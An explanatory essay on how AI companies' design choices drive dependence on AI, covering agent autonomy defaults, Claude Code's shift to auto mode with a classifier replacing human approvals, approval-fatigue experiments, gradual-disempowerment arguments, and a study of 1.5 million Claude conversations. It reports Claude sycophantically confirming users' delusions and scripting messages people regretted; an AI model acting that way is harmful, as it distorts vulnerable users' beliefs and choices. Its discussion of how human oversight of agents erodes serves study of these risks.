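# How AI companies' product and design choices shape society's dependence on AI

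## What developers control and what dependence means

Product design is one of many reasons people come to depend on artificial intelligence (AI). A developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains an AI model and builds apps and services on it. Before the first customer uses a product, the developer decides such things as whether the software asks before it acts, what the training rewards, how answers appear on the screen, and what the sales staff promise employers. A deployer is an organisation, often an employer, that uses a developer's AI in its own work or services, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant or a shop that answers its customers with another company's chatbot. Deployers and users then choose among the options the developer has left open.

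### Four kinds of choice

The clearest example is agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by acting on files, websites or other software. An agent asked to clear the duplicates out of a folder of family photographs can show each deletion and wait for approval, or it can delete them all and report afterwards. The developer chooses which of these is the default, the setting a product has until someone changes it. Developers can later change the default. In August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, began by default to act after an automated check instead of a user's approval on most subscription plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains.

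Developers also choose what to tune a chatbot for. For example, a chatbot might give a student the synonym they asked for, then offer to rewrite the whole paragraph and ask how the essay is going. These additions may well help the student, but they also lengthen the visit. Developers that judge their models by an engagement metric, such as the share of people who return daily, will tend to produce chatbots that add more of them.

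Developers also control how a product lets people hand over a decision. It can show someone who needs a vacuum cleaner five models with the case for and against each, or one recommendation and a button that buys it. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes assistants that compare prices, look for deals and in some cases make the purchase. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports, citing the National Retail Federation, a trade group, that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend.

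Developers' remaining choice is which products to sell to employers and how to market them. A phone company might buy an agent that answers billing questions, then stop replacing call-centre staff who leave. The developer built the agent and may have advertised it as a substitute for staff, but the phone company decided to stop hiring.

The first of these choices is how much an agent does on its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that this is a design decision separate from the model's capability. In their example, the model, tools, computer and request (for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. As an operator, the user plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand. As a collaborator, the user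 edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over the work. At the two highest levels of autonomy, the user is an approver and then an observer. Capability still matters, because a weak model should not be left alone with a hard task, but a strong model can be used with any of the five roles. The roles differ in how much the user supervises the agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that an agent gains autonomy only when outside direction and oversight become less frequent or weaker.

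### Who sets what

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that others can, including users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI calls "developers". One setting in Anthropic's programming agent is layered in a similar way. Anthropic picks the default mode, a customer's administrator can set a different default for the whole organisation or switch the automatic mode off, and users can otherwise change modes with a keystroke.

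The same division runs through all four kinds of choice, though the shares differ.

| Choice | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of agents | The default, and which modes exist at all | Which modes staff may use | The mode for a given task |
| Engagement | What training rewards; memory, tone, reminders | The persona and instructions of a chatbot it builds on the model | How often to come back, and for what |
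| Handing over decisions | Whether the screen shows a verdict, or the grounds for one | Which decisions at work go through the tool | Whether to check before acting |
| Automation for employers | What the agent can do, its price, the sales pitch | Which tasks it takes over and which staff stay | Very little |

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of misplaced trust into three groups. The first is the model's humanlike language, confident tone and sycophancy, meaning its tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The second is the design of the interface, including whether it signals uncertainty or slows people down. The third is users' limited time and attention and their varying expertise. A developer controls the model and, in its own products, the interface. A hospital that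 buys a diagnostic assistant can order its doctors to double-check the results, but it cannot easily add a reliable measure of confidence that the model lacks.

Deployers can also undo a developer's safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, records one participant's view that firms buying or licensing models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" because they have incentives to do so. This is a single opinion, but it identifies a limit on what a developer's safeguards can achieve once the product is part of another company's business.

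### From reliance to dependence

Reliance means using AI for a task, whether or not the user could still do the task or judge the result without it. Most reliance is harmless. Overreliance means accepting AI output or advice where it is wrong or unsuited to the person. It is a behavior, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, and need not involve any particular feeling. For example, a programmer who accepts code with a security hole has overrelied even if they knew enough to spot the hole. Dependence is reliance that a person or institution can no longer give up, or check, without unacceptable difficulty or loss. Displacement means people lose paid work because AI does it.

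A bookkeeper at a small firm who lets an AI model reconcile the monthly accounts and then reads through the result is relying on the model. If the model files a loan repayment as an expense one busy month and the bookkeeper approves it, that is overreliance. If, two years later, the firm has cancelled its old software, a colleague who used to do the reconciling has lost the job to the model, and the bookkeeper no longer remembers the rules well enough to find an error, then the firm depends on the model and the colleague has been displaced.

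The firm would have become just as dependent if the model had made no mistakes and the loan had been filed correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish single failures of judgement from a lasting pattern of substituting a system for one's own thinking. The two can reinforce each other, but either can occur alone.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude need not teach them unless they have said they want to improve. This test works well against flattery and compulsion, but less well for the bookkeeper, who would probably have endorsed each step at the time. It also does little to account for burdens on a colleague.

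Ibrahim and colleagues argue that dependence on AI could do harm even if giving up mental arithmetic for calculators did not, because a calculator is highly reliable, it replaces a narrow skill, and its errors usually matter little. Language models can replace writing, reasoning and judgement at once, and they are not yet reliably right about everything people ask. The point about reliability will weaken as models improve. The point about judgement seems stronger to me, because people who cannot weigh evidence also cannot tell when to trust the model.

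A whole society can become dependent on AI, just as one bookkeeper can, in at least three ways. The first is that skills lapse, which can happen even if no one forgets anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms and individuals stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over, sometimes well before it does. The next generation then never learns them.

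Alternatives to AI also disappear. Once most customers book, complain and apply through AI, a staffed phone line costs too much to keep open, and the people who preferred it have to switch. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture and social life, where doing without AI could become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer.

Institutions also reorganise around the tool. A hospital department that trusts its diagnostic system changes its shifts, training and sign-off procedures to fit, with fewer people checking. To stop using the system, the hospital would then have to reorganise the department as well as cancel a subscription. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes the judgement that overreliance is extremely hard to reverse at this stage.

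The evidence for the three routes is uneven. For skills and habits, Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people who wrote with a model's help produced less varied ideas, and continued to do so after they no longer had the model. The case for the other two routes rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### Why defaults matter

A default can have a large effect on what people choose, even though it leaves every option open. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large US company that had changed one rule of its 401(k), an employer-run retirement saving plan. New employees had previously needed to sign up, but now the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Participation among new hires rose by 48 percentage points. Across the whole workforce, much of which had been hired under the old rule, participation was up by 11 points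 after fifteen months, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues.

Later research found a smaller long-run effect. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic saving policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up on their own, many people changed jobs early, and leavers cashed out 42% of their balances. Some plans also raised contributions every year by default, but only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and only 29% were still accepting them by the third. The jump in participation that Madrian and Shea found still stands, but these results show that a large initial effect on behaviour can shrink over time.

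The question for AI is therefore whether people can still change course later. An employee who missed automatic enrolment could join the plan in year three, having lost some savings. A programmer who has let an agent act unsupervised for three years may find its work harder to review than on the first day. If so, the effects of defaults would fade less in AI products than in pension plans, but this is a conjecture that studies of retirement saving cannot test.

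### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most far-reaching account of where society-wide dependence on AI could lead. The outcome it describes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate control, since people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly to these systems having needed people in order to run. Firms need workers, so money flows to households (labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century), and firms then make what households want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights, and soldiers can refuse orders.

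AI can remove that need. If it does most of the work, wages stop being the main way people get money and economic influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, and an automated security force is less likely to refuse orders. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, such as addictive media, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did. The losses then spread from one system to another. Companies that grow rich on automation can spend the money on lobbying, and a state that replaces lost wages gains leverage over everyone who lives on the payments. If this continues, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

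*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that nobody would stop the handover of control to AI because the first to hand over control succeed. In its example, a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, and its rivals copy it. A board tries to overrule its AI only much later, and the share price falls.

The profile also lists reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and systems that are not scheming against anyone may never cause a catastrophe on this scale. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. The historical premise is also hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has ever seen a society that did not need its people. Their closest comparison is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. Norway is not clear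 evidence either way, because it has both oil and a healthy democracy but was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

Product design most directly affects the step at which AI takes over human work and thought, though it cannot change the premises about how societies have worked. When an agent treats its user as a collaborator, the user comes away understanding the task, and Feng and colleagues recommend this arrangement where people want to build skills. Design also affects the step at which AI amplifies a bad incentive. Developers choose whether to train a model to hold users' attention, and OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good.

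Developers can do little about competition through product design. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not, and states face the same pressure in defence. A developer that builds caution into its agents may lose customers to a rival. Product design also cannot determine what a government taxes or how much political influence corporate wealth buys. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

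### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A developer is causally responsible for an outcome if a different choice by the developer would have prevented it or made it less likely. Several parties can be causally responsible for the same outcome, as the phone company and its supplier are. Moral responsibility also depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and on whether it had a reasonable alternative. Legal responsibility exists where a statute or a court imposes a duty or a liability, so it can differ between jurisdictions even for the same product. A company can therefore cause a loss without deserving blame, and it can be blameworthy even where no law applies. People disagree about how far control over design makes a developer morally responsible for the outcomes it causes.

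## Claude Code: from asking permission to acting by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits the files in a software project and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can install a program, run a test or delete a folder. If a booking site charges some customers twice, a programmer can ask Claude Code to find out why, and it will search the code, change a few lines, run the tests and try again until they pass. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so how often it stops to ask permission noticeably affects their working day.

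### How the default changed

At first, Claude Code asked for the user's approval before each file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this default as "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that it kept people from starting a large task and leaving it to run.

That announcement, dated 24 March 2026, introduced auto mode, an optional alternative to the permission prompts in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic offered it first to customers on its Team plan and to everyone by 10 July. Before auto mode, the most drastic way to avoid the prompts was a setting with "dangerously" in its name, which skipped the checks altogether. Anthropic acknowledged that some developers used it.

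On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change applied automatically to people who had never touched the setting, while those who had picked another mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, at first had to opt in to auto mode. The Claude Code changelog entry for 28 September (Anthropic, 2026) extends the new default to "every plan and provider", for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions. Organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. So do runs that a script launches with nobody watching. In those runs, the agent cannot take an action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it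 beforehand. Anthropic switched some of these unattended runs to auto mode on 29 September, then switched them back on 16 October.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators are due to get an email before the change reaches their organisations.

OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has different defaults. It can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but by default it has no network access and cannot write anywhere else, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It has to ask the user before going beyond those limits. OpenAI also offers an automatic reviewer that answers these requests in the user's place without changing the limits, as described in *Auto-review*. In the desktop app, users must first enable the reviewer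 in the settings and then select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide.

| Default | What the agent does unasked | Who decides about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, before the change | Little beyond reading files | The user, one action at a time |
| Claude Code, now | Most of its work | An automatic check, and occasionally the user |
| Codex, now | Edits and routine commands inside the project folder | The user |

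Anthropic therefore had options besides asking permission for everything or letting a model decide. Restricting the agent to the project folder removes most of the prompts and still leaves a person to decide about the riskier steps. Claude Code also offers this kind of restriction, and users can combine it with auto mode. On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, the Codex user remains an approver with fewer things to approve, while Claude Code's new default moves the user most of the way to observer.

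### What users did while the prompts were on

Many users were letting Claude Code act without asking permission before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions auto-approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

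The researchers looked only at users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user, starting about five sessions a day. People who distrusted the tool had presumably stopped using it long before then, and their departure may account for part of the increase.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic takes this to mean that as people gain experience, they supervise the agent by watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

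That may be right, but the reasons for the interruptions make it less convincing. When the researchers had Claude sort them, the largest group, 32%, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Most of this looks like ordinary steering, which is weak evidence of whether users would notice a command that was about to wipe a disk. The researchers also point out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input anyway. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more modestly, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

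Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were gradually letting the agent do more of what it could already do. This length fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

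By June, many users had turned off at least some of the permission prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands through without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others were so broad that they had the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed entirely. For those sessions, the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review at all, which seems to be Anthropic's best argument for the change.

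The company also reports that users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of an agent's actions if 97% were harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task before starting.

Users may reject a plan simply because they want to change it, not because it is dangerous. They pick "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change, which takes almost no effort. But they have to look at the plan before they can ask for changes. If the agent proposes to fix the double charges by rewriting the payment module, for example, a programmer who knows that a colleague is replacing that module next month can say so. The same programmer has nothing to add when the agent asks for the fortieth time to run a test script.

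### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

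Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that the check had let through. In this experiment, keeping the permission prompts on top of the automatic check would have prevented those six dangerous commands, but every tester would still have had to click through all the harmless ones.

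The testers also stopped fewer of the planted commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, the tendency to accept prompts without reading them after seeing many. But unless Anthropic chose the moment of the planted command at random, some of the drop could come from testers who clicked faster, because they would have seen more prompts by the time the command appeared.

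However, the testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands early in the session, before they had much chance to tire, so fatigue cannot be the main problem. Either the prompts were hard to judge from the start or the experiment gave people little reason to try.

The second possibility is the study's most serious weakness. The testers were not working on their own code. Someone who approves a command that deletes a stranger's practice project loses nothing, and could reasonably assume that a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. A programmer with three weeks of unsaved work in the folder would probably read more carefully, though it is hard to say how much more. The testers knew that someone was assessing them, which should have made them more careful than usual, but they still did not get past 17%.

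Anthropic also commissioned the study, sells the product and published the result as part of its case for the new default. This is a reason to examine the choice of comparison, though not to disbelieve the counts. The size of the gap depends on which commands went into the prompts and on what the study measured. The headline figures cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Readers would also want to know how many harmless commands the testers and the check each refused. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, agreed in August that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

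Data from real use point in the same direction. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on real projects, so the complaint about the testers doesn't apply. But auto mode was still optional, and the people who switched it on may have been more skilled or used it for safer jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

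Together, these findings are good evidence that an automatic check stops more dangerous commands than people do when they click through prompts one at a time. I would be surprised if a better study reversed that. They are much weaker evidence about human review in general, because the experiment relies on one kind of prompt, a single command shown in the middle of a task. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people behave differently when they are asked a different question. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

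Less evidence supports the October extension to other apps. The figures above are all specific to Claude Code, as Anthropic says in the same announcement. In February, its researchers had warned that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before release. When an agent rearranges a calendar or answers a landlord's email, the user has no tests to run.

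### The irony of automation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that approval prompts fail, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson. Their paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, came out in August, the same month as the new default. They argue that developers have left people to supervise agents without giving them what they need to do it, and that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people become less able to supervise the longer they do it.

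The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. An automated system takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the emergencies, but the routine work was what kept the operator in practice and aware of what the system was doing. The better the automation gets, the rarer and stranger the emergencies are, and the less prepared the operator is for them. A programmer who has let an agent handle every database update for a year will have to step in when one goes wrong, without having looked closely at the database in that time.

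Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse. The user has to get a task done while supervising the agent doing it, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People under that load fall back on shortcuts. They cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would then do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

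That finding makes it less reassuring that users seem to read plans. If approving a plan leads them to stop watching the agent, a careful review at the start will not catch it departing from the plan partway through.

There may also be a feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, and tired users approve anything fluent, the model will learn to be fluent. The paper presents this as a potential problem, and it is the most speculative part of the argument. Auto mode would probably weaken this loop, since it leaves fewer human approvals to learn from.

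The paper gives two reasons to doubt that people will learn what to expect from agents as they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while the work is still under way. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The first reason is a good one. The second is weaker because the February figures show users adapting within a few months, though nobody has shown whether they adapted well.

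Anthropic and its critics both think that approving every action is a poor form of supervision. Anthropic holds that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and advises policymakers against requiring people to approve each action. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the definition of oversight matters in practice, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Mitchell and colleagues would say that people gradually lose the ability to intervene. The two sides disagree about whether someone who no longer approves individual actions still understands enough to notice when to step in.

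Neither side has measured this over years. Mitchell and colleagues draw on many kinds of research, some of it far from programming, such as early brain measurements of people writing essays with a chatbot. The February study covers a few months and counts how often people interrupted, but it doesn't establish whether they did so at the right moments.

Auto mode also makes Claude Code stop less often to ask for clarification, which Anthropic's own researchers had called an important kind of oversight. In February they found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for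 clarifying questions". The tester experiment measured whether people catch bad commands, so it had no bearing on this change. A question such as "should old customers keep their discount?" lets a user influence the work even when nothing dangerous is happening.

### What could replace the prompts

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, set out what a person needs in order to supervise an agent. The supervisor has to know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done. Companies tend to supply only the last of these, in the form of pause buttons and approval prompts. As Passi and Singh point out, a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Their fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory, where a correct-looking result can hide a shortcut that makes it scientifically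 worthless. (Passi is also an author of the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works are not independent of each other.)

Under several of the proposed remedies, agents would ask people less often, but about bigger things. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the changes, so that the user can judge them as a whole. They would also have developers define in advance which actions need a human decision, and would let automated checks cover properties that need no judgement. So far, their list is compatible with auto mode.

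Other proposals deliberately slow people down. The user might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question at a risky moment, such as what their approval depends on. This should discourage people from approving automatically, but they may not like it. There is early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to curb overreliance, which gives a developer with competitors a reason to leave these steps out.

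They also propose occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic did essentially this to its 1,053 testers, but the proposal would make it routine. An employer could treat the misses as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, but could also use them in a performance review. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

Deployers are responsible for much of the rest. Employers can rotate people between tasks, have them do some of the work without AI to keep them in practice, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. Passi and Singh add that people overseeing AI need the time, training and authority to do so, and that organisations should make sure they can get the records when something goes wrong. They ask developers for better ways to steer an agent before it starts and to trace a finished result back to the steps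 that produced it.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these proposals on coding agents. One would be easy to try because Claude Code already has the necessary parts. In its plan mode, the agent researches the task and proposes changes, and normally waits for approval before it edits anything. Anthropic could have made plan mode the default for large tasks, with auto mode taking over once the user has approved the plan. Approving a plan would be a nuisance in a typical 45-second turn, but it seems a small inconvenience in a 45-minute one. It would also let users decide at a stage where people have shown that they use that control.

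Anthropic kept plan mode, but the product's design leads users away from close supervision. When a user approves a plan, the first choice on the list is normally to continue in auto mode. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so a user who is tired of the prompts can stop them with one answer.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

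Users save time, and those who used to click through or bypass every prompt are probably safer too. Tasks can now run overnight, as they do at Nuro, a customer Anthropic quotes, where agents return finished changes by morning. Anthropic also reports that customers using auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for review). But teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, and the number of pull requests does not measure code quality.

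Anthropic also benefits from auto mode, which makes its models more practical for jobs that last hours and gives people who hand over such jobs more reason to pay for a larger plan. However, it stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses. Its staff told Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode", so the company has at least removed the prompts for its own code as well as for its customers.

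Acting by default is most likely to hurt careful users who read the permission prompts. The averages in Anthropic's data don't describe these users, who now have a weaker default and must know enough to change it. Switching back is easy, but it would be little use to someone who could no longer follow the commands. Separate experiments examine how AI affects programmers' skills.

Control has shifted from the user to the model more than responsibility has. A user who approved a destructive command under the old default had made the decision, however absent-mindedly, whereas under the new one Anthropic's model makes it. But Anthropic tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace their review of sensitive operations. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to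 prevent it. Administrators can avoid this by turning auto mode off for a whole organisation. Garner Health instead made it the default for all 550 of its employees.

People who don't use the agent but are affected by what it does can't change its permission settings. If an agent deletes a dental practice's records, the patients lose their appointments whether a tired programmer approved the command or an automatic check let it through. Going by Anthropic's figures, the patients are probably better off with the automatic check, but they depend on the company's measurements being right and had no part in the decision.

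## When people let a chatbot decide: 1.5 million Claude conversations

People who ask the Claude chatbot whether their partner is manipulative, or what to write to a sister they have fallen out with, can't test the answer the way a programmer tests code. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) is the first large-scale attempt to measure how often and how far people hand over this kind of judgement. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

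### What the researchers looked for

The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to judge by values that are not their own, or leads them to act against their values. Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might wrongly persuade them that they are unsuited to other work, or get them to weigh salary and titles above the creative work they care about. It might also write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

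This is narrower than dependence. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone with GPS who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is no worse off. The bookkeeper who can no longer check the accounts might not count either. Following advice that serves what the person wants also doesn't count.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mostly rated the potential for harm. They compare this to a doctor's appointment. The doctor explains the illness and controls the prescription, and so could always mislead or overrule the patient, though most doctors don't.

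The sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version. AI models analysed the conversations, and no person read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm and wrote short descriptions. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The phrases these summaries attribute to users are illustrative, not word-for-word quotations.

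Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild. A case is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up, or if the user systematically hands over moral judgement or hands over decisions across many parts of life.

The ratings are less exact than readers might expect from such a large sample. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. Moderate cases of distorted belief were about five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus had rated one in ten of them too high, the severe count would have grown by about half. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

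### How often it happened

| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 7,700 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1,700 |

The last column assumes a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day, which is a round number, not an estimate for Claude. Dividing 10,000,000 by 1,300 gives about 7,700 conversations a day in which the chatbot might seriously distort what someone believes. Sharma and colleagues do the same calculation for 100 million conversations and get 76,000 a day. Adding the three counts together could count some conversations and people more than once, because one conversation can appear in several rows and one person can have several conversations.

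They also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted acting on Claude's advice or who had acted on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. For the same hypothetical chatbot, that would be 4,800 and 1,800 conversations a day.

The potential for harm varied widely by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software. About 40% of all conversations involved software, which lowers the overall rate. The rate for relationships and lifestyle, about one in twelve, is therefore a better guide than one in 1,300 for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about a marriage.

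The researchers also rated four circumstances that they expected to make harm more likely. The most common was vulnerability, for example after a bereavement or during a mental health crisis, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. Emotional attachment to Claude was severe in 1 in 1,200, and users couldn't get through the day without it in 1 in 2,500. Users treated Claude as an authority to obey in 1 in 3,900, in some cases calling it "Master". When any of these was more severe, the conversation more often had potential for harm and more often showed signs that harm had followed.

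This indicates who is asking, though it doesn't establish that vulnerability causes the harm. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the person's other support had collapsed, because friends, family or professionals were absent or estranged, or because the person had rejected their help. One example question is "should I shower or eat first". Sharma and colleagues add that in an acute crisis, a chatbot should put safety ahead of encouraging people to decide for themselves.

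Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase took several months, whereas a new model would change behaviour on the day of its release, so the new models may not explain it. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too. Claude may also have got better at routine tasks, so that fewer people complained about plain mistakes and personal conversations became a larger share of those that users rated. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude itself got worse.

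### Messages people regretted

Claude most often took over an action by writing the full text for the user. In one group of cases, users told Claude how a romance was going and asked what to say next, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them the exact wording, including emojis, along with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" and an estimate of the chances of success. The users sent each message more or less unchanged, then came back for the next one.

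In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon called the message a mistake, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had been blocked or rejected, and others had made a family quarrel worse.

These people asked for a script and Claude wrote one. Anthropic describes the general pattern as people voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliges. That description is fair, but Anthropic also trained Claude to oblige. Claude could have asked what the user wanted the other person to understand, and then helped them say it.

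Claude usually contributed to distorted beliefs by agreeing with users, and seldom by inventing anything. A user would suggest that colleagues or the police were watching them, Claude would reply with something like "CONFIRMED", and the theory would grow. Most users who acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, continued to hold them.

### Why people rate these conversations well

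Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for each of the three kinds of harm. When users rate a conversation, they already have a finished message or a reassuring judgment, and any harm comes later, often outside the chat.

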